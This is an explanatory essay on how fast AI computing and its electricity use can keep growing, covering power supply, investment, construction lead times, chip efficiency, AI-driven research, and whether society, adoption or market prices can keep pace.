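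The leading AI developers are growing faster than the industry. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI expects its data-centre capacity to reach the low double digits of gigawatts in 2027, up from 1.9 in 2025. If that means 12 gigawatts, its capacity would grow 2.5 times a year, down from 3 times a year between 2023 and 2025. Outside forecasters expect OpenAI and Anthropic to have 5 to 6 gigawatts each by the end of 2026. That would be less than a fifth of the world total if the total doubled that year, so both companies could keep outgrowing the industry for several years by taking a larger share.

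### How long AI's power use can keep doubling

The world's power plants produce about 3,500 gigawatts on average. AI's power use would have to double about seven times from 30 gigawatts to match that. If it doubled every year, it would get there late in 2032. If it doubled every ten months, as it does at the largest sites, it would take less than six years. If computing power grew 2.5 times a year and chips became 40 per cent more efficient each year, power use would grow about 1.8 times a year and get there in a little over eight years.

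Like Jevons's table of British coal consumption, this calculation describes something that can't happen. AI will not use all the world's electricity, so its growth has to slow unless the supply of power expands enormously. The next table shows that the difficulty starts well before 2032. It assumes that capacity doubles every year and that data centres use 70 per cent of it on average.

| Year | AI capacity at year's end (GW) | Increase in average use during the year (GW) |
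|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 60 | 21 |
| 2027 | 120 | 42 |
| 2028 | 240 | 84 |
| 2029 | 480 | 168 |
| 2030 | 960 | 336 |

World electricity output has been growing by roughly 3 to 4 per cent a year, or about 105 to 140 gigawatts. If AI kept doubling every year, it would need most of that increase in 2028 and more than all of it in 2029. Electric cars, air conditioning and factories in poorer countries would also need that power. AI's yearly doubling will probably end before 2030 unless the world starts to build power plants much faster.

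Money could run short at about the same time. Investment in AI data centres, hardware and networking was 1.4 per cent of American GDP in the first quarter of 2026, twice its earlier share, according to Epoch AI. Chip performance per dollar rises 49 per cent a year, so buying 2.5 times as much computing each year takes about 1.7 times as much money. At that rate, investment would reach roughly 10 per cent of GDP by early 2030. AI would have to earn a great deal by then for lenders and shareholders to keep funding it.

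### What forecasters expected

In 2024 Epoch AI examined whether the computing used to train AI models could keep growing fourfold a year until 2030. It concluded that a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ calculations, about 10,000 times the size of GPT-4's, would probably be feasible by then. Besides power and chips, Epoch considered whether developers would run out of training data and whether delays in moving data between chips would limit the size of a run. Neither seemed likely to stop growth before power did.

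Such a run would need much less power than its size suggests. It would take about 5,000 times as many calculations as training Meta's Llama 3.1, which required 27 megawatts. But the researchers expected chips to become four times as efficient, less precise arithmetic to halve the energy per calculation, and runs to last three times as long. Together those changes would reduce the power needed by a factor of 24, to about 6 gigawatts.

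Training has roughly kept to this schedule. The largest training run that Epoch AI knew of in 2026 used about 5 × 10²⁶ calculations, though developers don't always disclose how much computing they use. That run produced xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025. A run of the forecast size would be 400 times larger. If the largest runs grow fivefold each year, developers would reach that size early in 2029.

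The 2024 forecast for electricity was far too low. Its central estimate was that American data centres would have about 30 gigawatts for AI by 2030, up from 3 in 2023. The United States has received 72 per cent of the AI computing power sold since 2022, so it probably had about 22 of the world's 30 gigawatts by the end of 2025. That would mean 70 per cent of the expected seven-year increase came in two years. The forecast was based on how fast utilities planned to grow, which turned out to be a poor guide to how much power AI companies would find.

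Later forecasts are higher. Behr (2025), in *AI may need the power equivalent of 50 large nuclear plants*, reported that in August 2025 the Electric Power Research Institute expected AI's peak demand in the United States to reach 50 gigawatts by 2030, more than half the capacity of all American nuclear plants. According to Latitude Media, the institute's starting figure was only 5 gigawatts. A few months of growth can't explain the gap between 5 and 22 gigawatts, so the two estimates must count different things. By July 2026 Ostrovsky thought American AI data centres could need 100 gigawatts by the end of the decade.

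Even reaching 100 gigawatts in five years would be a marked slowdown. Capacity would grow from 22 gigawatts by about 35 per cent a year, doubling every 27 months instead of every 12. At the present rate, it would pass 100 gigawatts early in 2028. But if chips kept getting 40 per cent more efficient each year, American AI computing would still grow 1.9-fold each year.

Announced projects are a poor basis for a forecast. Giant data centres announced in 2025 had double the planned power of those announced in 2024, according to Uptime Institute's *Giant data center power plans reach extreme levels* (2026). Uptime expects developers to build half of the proposals above 100 megawatts, and half of those to reach their planned capacity. About 25 per cent of the planned power would then come into use, or somewhat more if the other completed sites reached part of their planned capacity. The Electric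 Power Research Institute (EPRI) also warns against treating announced capacity as a forecast of peak demand.

Sites already under construction give some evidence of a slowdown. Epoch AI knows of three that should set records for electricity capacity in 2028, each with about half the capacity that the recent trend predicts. If planned sites are included, growth falls from 2.3 times a year to 1.5 times, which means doubling every 20 months. Epoch AI calls this weak evidence because it depends on five planned sites whose dates and sizes could change. In June, it expected records for computing power to stall until the second half of 2027 and then return to trend. More efficient chips would help because they let a site's computing power grow faster than its electricity capacity.

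### Longer lead times at larger scale

Bigger projects also take longer. In 2025 Epoch AI estimated what a company has to do to expand its computing at different levels of investment.

| Investment in computing | Main task | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Under $30 million | Rent chips | Almost none |
| $30 million to $1 billion | Buy chips | About 6 months |
| About $3 billion | Build a data centre | 1–2 years |
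| $10–30 billion | Build a very large data centre or a power plant | 2–3 years |
| About $30 billion | Upgrade a chip factory | About 2 years |
| About $300 billion | Build a new chip factory | 4–5 years |

The lead time grows by roughly a year for each tenfold increase in scale. OpenAI had more than $15 billion worth of computing in 2025, and that stock was growing 2.2-fold a year. At that rate it would reach a trillion dollars around 2030. The researchers allow for longer lead times and put the date around 2035, which implies growth of about 50 per cent a year instead of 120.

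In Epoch's estimate, longer lead times slow growth because investors are cautious. They can't be sure that AI a thousand times larger will be profitable, so they spend in stages and wait to see what each stage earns. A longer lead time makes them wait longer at every stage. Longer lead times alone don't slow growth. If a company orders a data centre every year, each twice the size of the last, and each takes three years to build, its capacity still doubles every year once the first one opens. The researchers contrast this staged investment with GATE, an economic model in which the best policy would be to invest $25 trillion in AI immediately. They doubt that result, partly because the model leaves out much of the time that construction takes.

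So far, investors have not been that patient. OpenAI's president testified that the company would spend $50 billion on computing in 2026, three times as much as in 2025, according to Epoch AI. Companies are also building very large sites at close to the fast end of the estimated range, with a gigawatt data centre taking about 2.1 years from the start of construction, Epoch AI finds. The argument could still prove right later, when the next tenfold increase requires new chip factories and a mistake would cost hundreds of billions of dollars. The researchers thought the effect might be only half as large as they had estimated. They suggested that better measures of AI's economic value could let investors commit money sooner, and that robots might shorten construction.

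### Whether electricity is taking a larger share of the cost

Electricity is the most obvious candidate for an input whose cost falls too slowly. The cost of a computation is

hardware cost + (energy used × price of power),

with the building and its upkeep counted as hardware for simplicity. Electricity's share rises if hardware gets cheaper faster than chips become more efficient.

It does, by a narrow margin. Performance per dollar has grown by 49 per cent a year since 2023, according to Epoch AI, somewhat faster than the one-third a year used for the memory forecast above. Energy efficiency has grown by about 40 per cent a year, according to Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024). Records for single sites support that figure. Their computing power has grown 3.3-fold a year while their electricity use has grown 2.3-fold, an efficiency gain of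 about 43 per cent a year.

The table starts with electricity at 7 per cent of a data centre's cost and holds the price of power constant. The slower rate of 28 per cent is the average for 2010 to 2024 from Epoch's 2024 study.

| Yearly gain in energy efficiency | Power's share after 5 years | After 10 years | Years until power is half the cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 9% | 12% | 42 |
| 28% | 14% | 26% | 17 |
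| None | 36% | 80% | 6 or 7 |

At present rates, electricity would take about four decades to become half the cost of computing. If the price of electricity also rose by 5 per cent a year, this would take 23 years. It could happen much sooner if chips kept getting cheaper but stopped becoming more efficient, though there is no sign of that yet.

The margin could easily change because hardware performance per dollar improves unevenly. It hardly changed until the middle of 2024, then roughly doubled as buyers switched to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. The memory shortage of 2026 makes hardware more expensive, which reduces electricity's share of the cost but would leave AI companies with higher total costs.

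Developers have also found ways to do the same work with fewer calculations. Epoch AI found that the price per token of a given level of AI performance fell more than tenfold between April 2023 and March 2025, and that the yearly fall has ranged from 9-fold to 900-fold, depending on the task. A method that needs half as many calculations saves half the electricity and half the hardware, so electricity's share of the cost doesn't change. Costs as a whole are therefore falling much faster than the price of hardware, which leaves little support for the claim that they are falling too slowly to matter.

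### Getting more from the same hardware

If the supply of chips and power stopped growing tomorrow, AI would keep improving for some time. Developers would still find better training methods, and running each model with less computation and power would let the same data centres serve more people.

Counting calculations can also understate what new hardware can do. AI agents depend heavily on how fast chips can reach their memory and exchange data with one another. Epoch AI took this into account and found that the capacity to run agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while computing power had grown only 2.6-fold.

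Software could improve much faster if AI did the research. A developer could run thousands of copies of an AI system that can replace a researcher. Better methods would make each copy cheaper to run, so the developer could afford more of them. In principle, this could speed up AI progress without any new power plants.

The main objection is that AI research needs computing as well as ideas. Researchers test ideas by training models, so a thousand clever assistants are of limited use if they have to wait for the same chips. Developers already spend heavily on experiments. According to Ostrovsky, the final training run accounted for less than a quarter of spending on computing for research and development at OpenAI and two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai.

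The substitution formula used for the economy as a whole can show how hard this limit might be. Suppose that

research speed = 1 ÷ (0.5/L + 0.5/C),

where L is the amount of research labour, C is the computing available for experiments, and both start at 1. If AI increases research labour a hundredfold and computing stays the same, research goes only 1.98 times as fast. However many AI researchers there are, it can never go more than twice as fast. If computing for experiments also grows 2.5 times, research speeds up nearly fivefold.

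The ceiling depends on computing's starting weight and the elasticity of substitution, and nobody has measured either well. If computing starts with a weight of 0.2 instead of 0.5, the limit is five times the original speed instead of two. If the elasticity is 1 instead of 0.5, with equal weights, a hundred times as much labour makes research ten times as fast, and there is no ceiling. AI researchers might replace computing by choosing better experiments, testing ideas on smaller models or finding mistakes before an expensive run. But they would also use computing, so a company would have to divide its chips between running the researchers and running their experiments.

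Even if scarce computing limits research to a small speedup, progress could still be faster than people would find comfortable. For example, if human researchers would have halved the computing needed for a given result every eight months, doubling the speed of research would shorten that to four months. After two years, the same hardware could do 64 times as much instead of 8 times, provided that new ideas did not become harder to find.

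### What a human-scale pace would be

The next table shows how long several kinds of adaptation take and how much computing grows in that time, to test whether AI is growing at a human-scale pace. The fast column uses the present growth rate of 2.5 times a year. The slow column assumes that AI's power supply grows by only 15 per cent a year, the central rate in Epoch's 2024 study for American data centres, and that chips become 40 per cent more efficient each year, so computing grows about 1.6 times a year.

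| Change | Time needed | Growth in computing, fast | Growth in computing, slow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining through a two-year college course | 2 years | 6 times | 2.6 times |
| Passing the European Union's AI Act, from proposal to entry into force | 3.3 years | 21 times | 4.8 times |
| Building a large gas power plant | up to 4 years | 39 times | 6.7 times |
| Adding power lines and generation to a grid | up to 10 years | over 9,000 times | 117 times |

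The ten-year figure comes from Energy Central. In the fast case, AI would need more electricity in ten years than the whole world produces now, so only the slow column is realistic over that period.

By this measure, the present pace is much too fast. A worker who starts a two-year course chooses a trade based on what AI can do at the time, but by graduation the industry's quarterly purchases of computing have grown sixfold. An electrician's apprenticeship takes even longer, at four or five years. Lawmakers have a similar problem. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and legislators had to add rules for general-purpose models while they were still negotiating the law.

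A modest slowdown would not be enough. Suppose people could cope if computing no more than doubled in the time it took to pass the AI Act, which means growing by about 23 per cent a year at most. Since chips become 40 per cent more efficient each year, AI's electricity use would have to shrink by about 12 per cent a year. Neither a one-time delay nor a power shortage that only slowed the construction of data centres could achieve that.

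However, growth in computing power overstates how much the technology changes. On an index that Epoch AI uses to compare models, the best score has risen by a steady 14 points a year since September 2024, while the computing used for training has grown fivefold a year. Each similar improvement has taken several times as much computing as the last, so a twentyfold increase in computing doesn't make AI twenty times as capable. Still, 14 points a year is more than double the 6 points that Epoch measured for models without step-by-step reasoning. An index also can't measure how many jobs a further 14 points would affect, and a small improvement can matter a great deal if it lets a system finish a task without help.

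### Whether adoption is the real limit

People who expect slow change usually cite slow adoption rather than limits on computing. Narayanan and Kapoor's timescale of decades allows for the time organisations take to redesign their work around a new technology, and Cowen expects regulators, committees and reluctant colleagues to hold AI back. A hospital could buy access to an excellent diagnostic system in an afternoon and then spend years deciding who is responsible for its mistakes. If adoption is the main limit, an electricity shortage might delay new models but have little effect on how fast life changes.

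AI has already spread far more quickly than electricity did. ChatGPT had 50 million weekly users in 2023 and about 1 billion in June 2026, according to Ostrovsky. Nearly all those people already had a phone or a computer, so no government had to run wires to each house. Revenue at the fastest-growing AI developer also rose about tenfold a year, which suggests that customers were paying for more use as well as trying it out.

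These figures measure how many people use AI, but not how much it has changed them. Over 90 per cent of American AI users rely on free chatbots, and someone who asks one for a recipe each week counts as a weekly user. A company that gives its staff a chatbot has changed less than one that reorganises its departments around AI agents. The view that adoption is slow could therefore be right about most established organisations, even though a billion people use ChatGPT.

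For now, the supply of computing seems to limit AI more than a lack of willing users does. If customers could not find uses for AI, data centres would stand idle and the price of computing would fall. Instead, AI companies are paying record prices for memory, and TSMC expects the shortage of its chips to get worse in 2027. Some of that demand comes from developers training new models in the hope of future sales, and it could collapse if those sales don't come.

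New companies may also avoid the delays that slow older ones, because a firm that starts with AI agents has no departments to reorganise and few workers to retrain. If it takes customers from an established firm, that firm's employees have to adapt at the newcomer's pace. In that case, slow adoption inside most organisations protects their workers less than Cowen's forecasts might suggest.

### What prices respond to

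A rising price can make AI companies economise, but nothing in a market ensures that the price will be high enough to give people time to adapt. The price of electricity depends on what it costs to generate and what buyers will pay. A clerk who needs two years to retrain and a legislature that needs three years to pass a law have no part in the sale. The cost of a data centre therefore leaves out their difficulties, which are an externality, like the pollution from xAI's turbines.

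Prices reflect one kind of harm, the loss to other buyers when AI companies outbid them for a scarce input. If AI companies want power that a steelworks or a household also needs, they have to pay more than those buyers would. But the price measures the loss only by what those buyers can pay. In the helium shortage, university laboratories shut down instruments while chipmakers kept working. Scarce inputs go to whoever can bid the most, which is usually the fast-growing industry rather than the people it disrupts.

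The market could still, by coincidence, slow AI growth to a pace people can manage. If AI earned little, investors would stop paying for larger data centres and growth would slow, perhaps enough for schools and legislatures to keep up. But this would happen when there was least disruption to worry about.

If AI becomes more useful, higher input prices will restrain it less. If better software let an H100 do work valuable enough to double its present rent, electricity would have to become about thirty times as expensive, instead of fifteen, to use up all of its income. A system that could replace many workers would be worth more, so its owner could outbid more people for electricity.
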